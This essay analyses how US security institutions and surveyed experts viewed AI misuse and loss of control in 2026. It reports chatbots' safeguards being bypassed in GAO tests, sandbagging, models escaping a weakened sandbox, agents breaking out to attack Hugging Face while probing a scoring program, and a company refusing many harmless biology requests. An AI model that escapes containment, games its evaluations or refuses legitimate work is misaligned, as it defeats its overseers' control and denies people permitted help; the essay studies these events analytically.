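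In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they tested two of the systems on a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two on economic damage through the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance from all four systems but got past it in less than 12 hours in each case. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable and published its findings in November without the prompts.

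The investigators did not measure uplift, the advantage AI gave them over an ordinary internet search. When Anthropic asked about it, the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The plans also drew on outside sources and the investigators' own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't always identify which parts came from ChatGPT. One trial per system is too few to rank the companies. The tests involved no biology, but they do show that determined users could get past the safeguards on the systems available that spring.

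### Misuse and misalignment

Kevin Walsh of the GAO drew a broader lesson, quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". Despite his wording, the problem was almost the opposite of loss of control, because the chatbots did what a person asked and the companies had failed to prevent it.

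A company can't learn whether its model is misaligned by testing how much the model helps a novice do harm. A model that obeyed every user would do badly on a misuse test because it would help terrorists, yet it might have no aims of its own. A model that refused every dangerous request could still have learned the wrong goal in training and be waiting for a chance to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the actors were the participants, and the trial tested what they could do with a tool.

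Tests for misuse depend on tests for misalignment, mainly rather than the reverse, because a misuse test assumes that the model shows its full ability when asked. If a misaligned model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging, testers may put it below a biological threshold it has really crossed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's 2025 framework made biology a tracked category, with established safety procedures. Sandbagging and autonomous replication were research categories because the company understood them less well and had weaker ways of testing for them.

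Anthropic makes its case about misalignment separately, using different evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training and direct assessments of behaviour, none of which measure how well a beginner grows cells.

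The tests Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5.2 look quite different from a biology trial. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version were also more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Biosafety offers no method for this problem, because a virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

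Some of the same precautions help against both misuse and misalignment. Secure data centres and close monitoring can stop a thief or an escaping system. A misaligned system could also do more harm if it knew a great deal of biology. Testing for a dangerous skill can expose misalignment by accident. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic, after the Hugging Face breach, found that its own models had got into real systems during evaluations. A filter that stops customers from receiving dangerous biological information wouldn't have prevented any of those breaches.

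### A borrowed method or a familiar way in

Biological misuse is arguably the clearest case in which people worried about AI borrowed from security practice. Anthropic says it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. AI companies' capability thresholds use categories from biosecurity, and the companies rely on these thresholds to decide which safeguards each model needs. However, much of this came from laboratory safety and public health, which only partly belong to national security. The measures against espionage and theft are the closest to defence practice.

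A more sceptical reading is that the concern began with loss of control, and biology gave officials a familiar way to understand it. A senator who had never heard of misalignment could still understand that AI might help a terrorist. The dates are consistent with this reading, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines with the wrong goals two decades before any company set a threshold for biological risk. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he gave most of his attention to the chance that AI would soon help people carry out biological attacks, and put autonomous systems among the longer-term risks.

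Amodei's testimony doesn't show that biology was a pretext. He said he chose it because the risk was both severe and near, which is a reason to worry about it as well as to mention it to Congress. The companies also didn't start with biology and add autonomy once officials were listening. Anthropic's first definition of ASL-3, in 2023, covered both models that raised the risk of catastrophic misuse and models that showed early signs of acting autonomously.

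The companies' later conduct also counts against the idea that their concern about biology was a pretext. Anthropic turns away most biology research requests on its most widely available top model, including many from customers with harmless purposes. A firm that cared about biology only as a talking point would have little reason to turn those customers away, though fear of regulators or scandal could explain some of the refusals. The evidence suggests that biosecurity supplied the testing methods and a danger that effective altruists already took seriously for its own sake. That danger was also much easier to explain to a government than the danger of a machine with the wrong goal.

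## What surveys and forecasts show

If biological misuse is easier to explain to a government than a machine with the wrong goal, security officials would probably worry more about misuse. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national-security professionals about both risks. They put misuse first, as expected, but also gave surprisingly high estimates of the chance that people will lose control of AI.

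### Who answered IST's questions

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that IST sent 350 invitations through professional contacts, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who completed the survey. It had about 70 questions, some only for specialists. IST collected the responses between 30 April and 15 July, 16 in interviews and the rest online.

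Of the 111 respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the report, said her institute had found such people very hard to reach, according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

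The respondents, however, were not typical of their profession. Some 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 per cent gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 35 per cent gave defence and weapons. Officers who had never dealt with AI were unlikely to be invited. Some respondents may have entered government through the fellowships that Open Philanthropy funded, but IST published no figure for ties to effective altruism.

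People who think AI risk is exaggerated may also have been less willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. About 240 of the 350 people invited did not complete them. In the extreme case where all of those people would have put the chance of losing control of AI below 10 per cent, the share who put it at 10 per cent or more would fall from 87 per cent to about 28 per cent. The figure for everyone invited is probably in between, and the figure for the whole profession could be lower still.

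### Threats, timelines and loss of control

When asked to name the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72 per cent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51 per cent, followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, both at 39 per cent. Analysts who assess threats by capability and intent would probably produce this order, because misuse involves an enemy who has both.

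The most common worry about military uses, which 62 per cent of respondents put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders could no longer keep up. Commanders could lose control this way even if the AI were not misaligned. They might let a system act without waiting for approval because they feared an enemy's system would act sooner.

IST also asked how likely it was that, within ten years, AI would operate outside human control with no way to regain that control. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents said at least 10 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, so respondents disagreed widely.

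The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) misreports this result, saying that 33 per cent of respondents expected such a loss of control. The 33 per cent was the median estimate. If only a third of respondents had expected a loss of control, the median could have been as low as zero, whereas a median of 33 per cent means that at least half of them gave a figure of 33 per cent or more.

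Most respondents nevertheless put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Someone who gives a 33 per cent chance of losing control and a 1 per cent chance of extinction expects at most about one loss of control in 33 to end in extinction. Effective altruists would usually count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The security professionals may have had something milder in mind, such as a self-copying program that nobody can remove from the internet.

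Respondents were split over whether reliable warning signs would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain. Thirty-nine per cent were confident they would, and 39 per cent were sceptical. The 42 people who took the cybersecurity section were also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

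The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never happen. A few respondents rejected these categories. One wrote that they were not useful for making policy, and others suspected companies of defining AGI to attract investors.

For each forecast, IST asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the event. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order. For example, someone might give AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2032 but only a 10 per cent chance by 2035, although the chance that something has already happened can't fall as time passes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept these people's middle dates and dropped the other two. Such errors are a reason for caution about the survey's other percentages, as is the wider dispute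 over whether such numbers mean anything.

In written answers, one respondent complained that leaders had focused so much on risk that they limited innovation. Another thought AI was becoming more powerful and dangerous sooner than expected. Some wanted to win a race with China, while others wanted to move resources to arms control even if the United States lost some capability.

### Estimated and acceptable risk

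The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked respondents to compare the danger with what they would tolerate, and to estimate how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty per cent of respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. A death toll of 10 million is far below extinction. COVID-19 exceeded it, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

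Respondents then said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35 per cent would accept a risk of less than 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent would accept a risk of 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept at least 20 per cent. A further 24 per cent were too uncertain to set a limit.

IST compared each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with that person's limit, the highest chance they would accept. A retired diplomat, for example, might put the chance at between 5 and 10 per cent but accept less than 1 per cent. If the catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, her estimate would amount to between 500,000 and a million deaths on average, and her limit to fewer than 100,000.

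Suppose a colleague chooses 1 to 5 per cent both for his estimate of the risk and for the limit he would accept. IST would place the two in the same range, and his answers wouldn't show whether his estimate is above or below his limit. He might, for example, think the risk is 4 per cent but accept only 2 per cent.

Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions:

| Estimate of catastrophe, compared with the person's own limit | People | Share |
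| --- | --- | --- |
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

IST's headline figure of 61 per cent combines the top two rows, so it is accurate as the share who put the risk "at or above" their limit. But a chart heading in the report says that most experts put it above their limit, when only 45 per cent did. Those 25 people are fewer than a quarter of all 111 respondents.

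IST could defend the larger figure, because another chart describes the limit as the level of risk at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable. The wording is ambiguous, but if respondents understood the question that way, the nine people in the middle row also thought the risk was too high.

Thinking the risk is too high did not lead to broad support for slowing down. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38 per cent chose a balanced approach, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. With 111 respondents, the gap between safety and speed is about three people. Someone could consistently think the risk unacceptable and still favour speed if they believed China would continue anyway and be less careful. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describes this competitive pressure.

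Respondents agreed more about particular limits. Ninety-six per cent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent wanted to stop AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Sixty-one per cent thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the ways to reduce catastrophic risk, and testing as the most effective.

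IST asked about the best approach to regulating AI cyber risks only in the cybersecurity section. Of those who answered, 36 per cent preferred federal minimum standards combined with rules for each industry, 31 per cent standards set industry by industry, and 26 per cent mandatory federal requirements across all industries. The press release adds these together and says that 93 per cent favoured mandatory regulation, which the answers don't support. Cybersecurity Dive reported the split correctly and highlighted the experts' worry that AI companies could shape the rules for their own benefit because the government depends so heavily on their expertise.

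### The sponsor and the calendar

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. It also paid for the Federation of American Scientists' report on AI. IST says that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, but a sponsor that campaigns against extreme AI risks could still influence which questions are asked. A defence ministry's survey might have asked mostly about drones, hacking and procurement, and so produced no estimate of permanent loss of control.

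The question about acceptable risk draws on the history of the atomic bomb. In the report's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's head, Philip Reiner, say they wanted a "Compton Constant" for AI, named after the limit on acceptable risk that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic test. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had used the same phrase in 2025 when he urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control. The idea therefore seems to have reached these security professionals partly through people already campaigning about AI.

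The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the publicity than in the data. The claims that most respondents' estimates exceeded their limits and that 93 per cent wanted mandatory rules exaggerate the support for caution. But IST also published results that are awkward for a campaign against extinction, including the low estimates of extinction and the near-even split over speed and safety, and described the survey's weaknesses in detail.

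The survey closed on 15 July, just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its high estimates of losing control can't be a reaction to the breach. News about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, may have raised them. Mauro quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents began answering soon after Anthropic announced the model. A survey taken that August might well have found more concern, though some people could have been reassured that OpenAI eventually contained the agents.

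### Foreign-policy experts and existential-risk leaders

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank whose members include many former officials, surveyed a different group at almost the same time. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal explain in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR recruited from its own members and from a network of foreign-policy institutes. Among those who gave personal details, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older.

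More than 80 per cent of these experts expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. Forty-six per cent expected that a few powerful developers would be able to build the most advanced systems, while 54 per cent expected that dozens would.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no question about human extinction, the probability of a catastrophe or the date of AGI. Its closest item on loss of control lists autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control as one of four possible causes of escalation between states. The results therefore can't show whether foreign-policy experts share effective altruists' main worry or have even considered it.

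The survey results show how readily people in this field think of nuclear precedents. One question was about the chance of a binding AI treaty with enforcement "analogous to the IAEA safeguards system". In answer to another, 43 per cent said that a binding treaty would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited who could have the weapons. Because CFR's questionnaire included the nuclear comparison, it is hard to tell how many respondents would have thought of it unprompted.

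CFR's summary of its results also goes beyond what the survey asked. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70 per cent consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. CFR had asked what effect an accident would have if it happened, and more than 70 per cent said that it would make governance more coherent, not that it was the most likely cause of change.

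A third survey covered people much closer to effective altruism. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed its guests, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers had chosen guests who worked on existential risk, so a high figure is to be expected.

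It is tempting to set that 25 per cent beside the security professionals' estimates, but the questions differ too much:

| Group | Event | Period | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security professionals | AI operates outside human control, with no way to regain it | Next ten years | Median of 33% |
| Security professionals | AI causes more than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave it a 10% chance or more |
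| Security professionals | AI causes human extinction | Next 50 years | Most respondents gave it less than a 1% chance |
| Existential-risk leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median of 25% |

The question for existential-risk leaders covered every cause, including nuclear war, and counted extinction together with an outcome people could survive. One guest put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he did not consider necessarily bad. Much of the apparent gap between the groups on extinction could therefore come from the word "disempowerment".

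Both groups expected AGI at about the same time, with medians of 2032 and 2033, but they defined it differently. The leaders' forecasts were for AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, many of which involve physical work, while IST's definition mainly concerned intellectual work. Several leaders said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. If they had forecast only intellectual work, their median might have been noticeably earlier than the security professionals'.

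Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted people working on existential risk to put more effort into the danger that a person or group would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the leaders leaned slightly against putting more effort into misaligned AI. They may still have worried about it, since the question was about extra effort and misalignment already received a lot.

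One of them explained the choice by arguing that security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so the community should spend less on it and more on the risk of an authoritarian state, which was more likely to come from those same agencies. Existential-risk scholars fear that such a state could become permanent.

### AI beside nuclear war and engineered pathogens

None of these surveys asked people to compare AI with the older dangers. The best-known figures for that comparison are in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century.

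Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or other risks. They made their forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, and were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI almost as much at the end as they had at the start.

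The table compares the tournament's median estimates for 2100 with Ord's. In the tournament, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists: catastrophe | Specialists: extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
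| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.07% | 8% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. A defence planner who wants to prevent mass death and a longtermist who wants to prevent extinction could therefore accept the same forecasts and still prioritise different dangers.

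Like Ord, both groups rated AI the most likely of the three dangers to cause extinction, but by a much smaller margin. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because his also cover catastrophes that people survive.

The specialists' columns can't show how a nuclear expert ranks AI, because the AI figures come from AI specialists, the nuclear figures from nuclear specialists, and the pathogen figures from biologists and others who study pandemics. About four in ten of the experts had been to an effective altruism meet-up. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

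The institute's newer work follows a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts it collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about the same size of catastrophe as in the tournament, but under different assumptions about how quickly AI improves by 2030. The AI experts' medians were:

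| Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Someone who thought these were the only possibilities, and equally likely, would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 6 per cent.

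This catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, at least 80 times IST's threshold. Anyone who gives the larger event a 5 per cent chance must give the smaller one at least as much. Yet 60 per cent of IST's respondents put the chance of AI killing 10 million people by 2050 below 5 per cent. This suggests that the security professionals thought mass death from AI less likely than AI experts did in the rapid scenario, even though the security professionals gave high estimates of losing control. The comparison is rough, since IST did not ask its respondents to assume rapid progress.

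The institute also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate among AI experts of the chance by 2100 was 15 per cent for all causes and 10 per cent for AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each person, and the median was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30 per cent with slow progress. It did not publish separate figures for nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

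AI's share of the total risk is difficult to interpret because the causes overlap. If a faulty AI warning started a nuclear war, one forecaster might attribute the war to AI and another to nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters gave AI a large share because they found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which it played no part. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial without it.

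The nuclear specialists in IST's survey also worried about that overlap. Forty-two people, mostly from defence and weapons work, answered its nuclear section. Half were concerned about adding AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons, and 21 per cent were positive. Their top risks were wrong or ambiguous advice from an AI system and people's tendency to trust a machine when under time pressure. Sixty-two per cent put each of these in their top three. Several described an accidental war that began with bad data, much like the false alarms nuclear planners have worried about since the Cold War.

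The 25 people who took the chemical and biological section also thought mainly about their own field. A third said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons, another 37 per cent expected it to within two or three years, and 12 per cent thought it unlikely ever to do so. Some insisted that growing and spreading a pathogen was still much harder than designing one. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said she was surprised by how much they agreed. According to Mauro, she thinks people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory agree much less about the danger. Novices' disappointing results in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might help explain these doubts.

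Nuclear and biological specialists therefore take AI seriously, mainly because it could worsen the dangers they study. IST did not ask them whether AI was a greater threat than nuclear war or a pandemic, so we don't know whether they would rank it first, as many effective altruists do. Strategists still worry about war. In a late-2024 survey published in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years, possibly a nuclear one.

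### Agreement without a common source

Surveys like these help show how security professionals have received the concern about AI. In 2026, many of those who worked on AI assigned a substantial probability to losing control of it, although they worried more about enemies and rarely expected extinction. Repeating the same questions every year with the same kinds of people could show whether the Hugging Face breach changed their minds.

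It is impossible to tell from the answers where respondents got the idea. An official who got it from reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 could put the chance of losing control at 33 per cent, and so could one who got it from twenty years of investigating false alarms in missile-warning systems. IST did not publish any results on where respondents got their views, and people often misremember this anyway.

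Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in AI's abilities. They may be right, but officials who work on AI policy also read published forecasts, and some may have repeated a date they had seen. By 2026 the effective altruism and national-security communities had shared grants, staff and meetings for nearly a decade. A survey of strategists from before 2000, with a question about machines escaping human control, would be much better evidence of where the worry began.

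## How governments' security institutions have responded

A survey records what officials think, but an official who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 33 per cent may work in a department ordered to adopt it faster. Strategies, budgets and directives are better evidence of what institutions do. Governments have treated AI as a way to gain an advantage over rivals, as a tool that enemies and criminals could use to make weapons, and as a technology that its makers could lose control of. Many official documents mention all three, so it matters more which ones governments backed with money, legal authority and enforceable rules.

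In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports and correspondence. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes one Air Force command's "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy", which is about organising data and training staff. Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people, but an American official who used the term in late 2026 may have meant only existing AI, such as a chatbot.

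### From the 2021 commission to the 2024 memorandum

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chair and Jason Matheny among its fifteen members. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. They recommended that the armed forces be ready to use AI by 2025 and that federal spending on non-military AI research reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Their concerns about AI systems themselves were mostly about whether people could rely on them. They also recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same.

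Matheny had written about human extinction fourteen years earlier, but the report he signed was mainly about competition. He was one of fifteen members, and Congress had asked how AI could serve national security, so he was unlikely to change the report's focus.

President Biden addressed all three concerns in his national security memorandum of October 2024. He told agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American developers from spies. He also told the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the development of other models that could. This last ability is similar to that of the machine-building machine Good described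 in 1965.

The agencies responsible for these tests had unequal authority. Biden assigned classified tests of hacking ability to the National Security Agency, and classified tests on nuclear and radiological weapons to the Energy Department, which maintains American warheads. Tests of autonomous behaviour stayed with the civilian institute, which needed the companies' consent. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024.

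Some of the officials who wrote the memorandum had worked at AI companies, including Teddy Collins, who had spent five years at DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The memorandum came closer than any earlier American security document to accepting the argument about loss of control of AI, but the officials who wrote it left office three months later.

Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* cites a 2024 study, funded by the State Department, that described unregulated AI as an "extinction-level threat". A contractor, Gladstone AI, wrote the study, which carried a notice that its views were not the government's. The study is therefore evidence that the department wanted the question examined, but not that it accepted the conclusion.

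In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the commission had recommended. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes this as a sign of growing international agreement. The rule is meant to keep people in control of machines, but it does not depend on a theory of misalignment. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses a case from September 1983 to explain why nuclear analysts worry about false alarms. A Soviet warning system misread sunlight on clouds and reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that five was too few for a real attack and that the new system might be wrong, so he did not report an attack.

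### Speed as policy

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His July 2025 action plan contained more than 90 measures. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, justified the plan by saying that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, as Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* recounts. That November, Trump launched a research programme called the Genesis Mission in an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's.

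The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) noted that American policy recognised new security risks from AI, including in nuclear and radiological weapons, but put competitiveness ahead of regulation. It thought American norms might be changing, though it was hard to be sure because the government had published no nuclear posture review in 2025.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes the order to put leading models "directly in the hands" of the department's three million staff, at every level of classification. In a speech broadcast by Democracy Now!, Hegseth promised an "AI-first warfighting force". In the strategy, he also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. His staff evidently knew "alignment" as the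 term AI safety researchers use for their central problem.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By September 2026 as many as two million people a week were using its AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital officer. He said at an event covered by MeriTalk that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform existed.

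Hegseth's strategy required new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the government briefly banned Anthropic and that the department made deals with other suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

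The dispute was about whether a supplier may limit what a military does with its product, although the department's post setting "Americanism" against effective altruism made it look like a quarrel about the movement. Anthropic's stated reasons for its limits were that current models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance on such a scale endangers civil liberties. An officer or a lawyer with no interest in human extinction could hold both views.

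In June 2026, a few months after officials had demanded freer military use of Anthropic's models, the government restricted foreign access to two of them. Governments treat any valuable weapon in much the same way. Like an export licence for centrifuge parts, the restriction can keep a dangerous tool from an adversary, but it has no effect on a model that misbehaves in an American data centre.

### The Hugging Face break-in

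Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No adversary was involved. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

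This makes the incident useful for judging how officials responded to the idea of losing control of AI. An analyst who calculates threat as capability multiplied by intent would find plenty of capability, but no hostile state, terrorist or criminal whose intent could be assessed. METR thought the agents had mainly been working out how the test's scoring program operated.

By September, pressure on Washington had grown. More than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the industry to slow down, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. The reporters Sanger and Volz described the government's response as close to paralysis. When asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead about what would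 happen "if we don't win AI". A few days later he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", and Vice President Vance compared AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

Stanley replied on 23 September in the language of arms control. He conceded that adopting any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The phrase makes sense only if AI is a weapon. "Unilateral" also misdescribes the proposals, because Amodei had asked for a global slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI, wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement. Stanley could fairly have answered that an American law would bind American companies immediately, while a treaty with China might never be agreed.

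Other officials who mentioned danger were referring to enemies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a cybersecurity conference that the administration wanted to keep the technology from "people who would do us harm". He did not directly address the agents that had broken out. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation.

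Officials' silence did not always mean they disagreed. Michael Garcia, who was a policy official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that "there is a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had telephoned Trump about policies they disliked, and that some of those policies were then changed or dropped. If he is right, some officials were more worried than their conduct suggested, which would fit the high estimates in the surveys.

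Sanger and Volz contrast this response with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 2001. Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and held that the government had to act even if the chance was remote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had recently put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 per cent. American officials have therefore been willing to act on much smaller probabilities than those effective altruists give. Unlike Hubinger, however, Cheney could point to an enemy with a known motive and to particular people whom the government could watch or arrest.

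### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration had one safety measure in place before July, an executive order from early that summer under which companies could choose to submit new models for a 30-day review. The order did not cover models that anyone can download.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six companies, which the White House later listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee supervise the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

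Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) notes that Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump said the group should ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

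Clayton presented this as a safety policy too. He said that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the country deal with them. That argument works for an enemy's cyberweapon, since the country with better AI can repair its software sooner. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a system that escapes from an American company does the same damage whether or not China is behind in AI.

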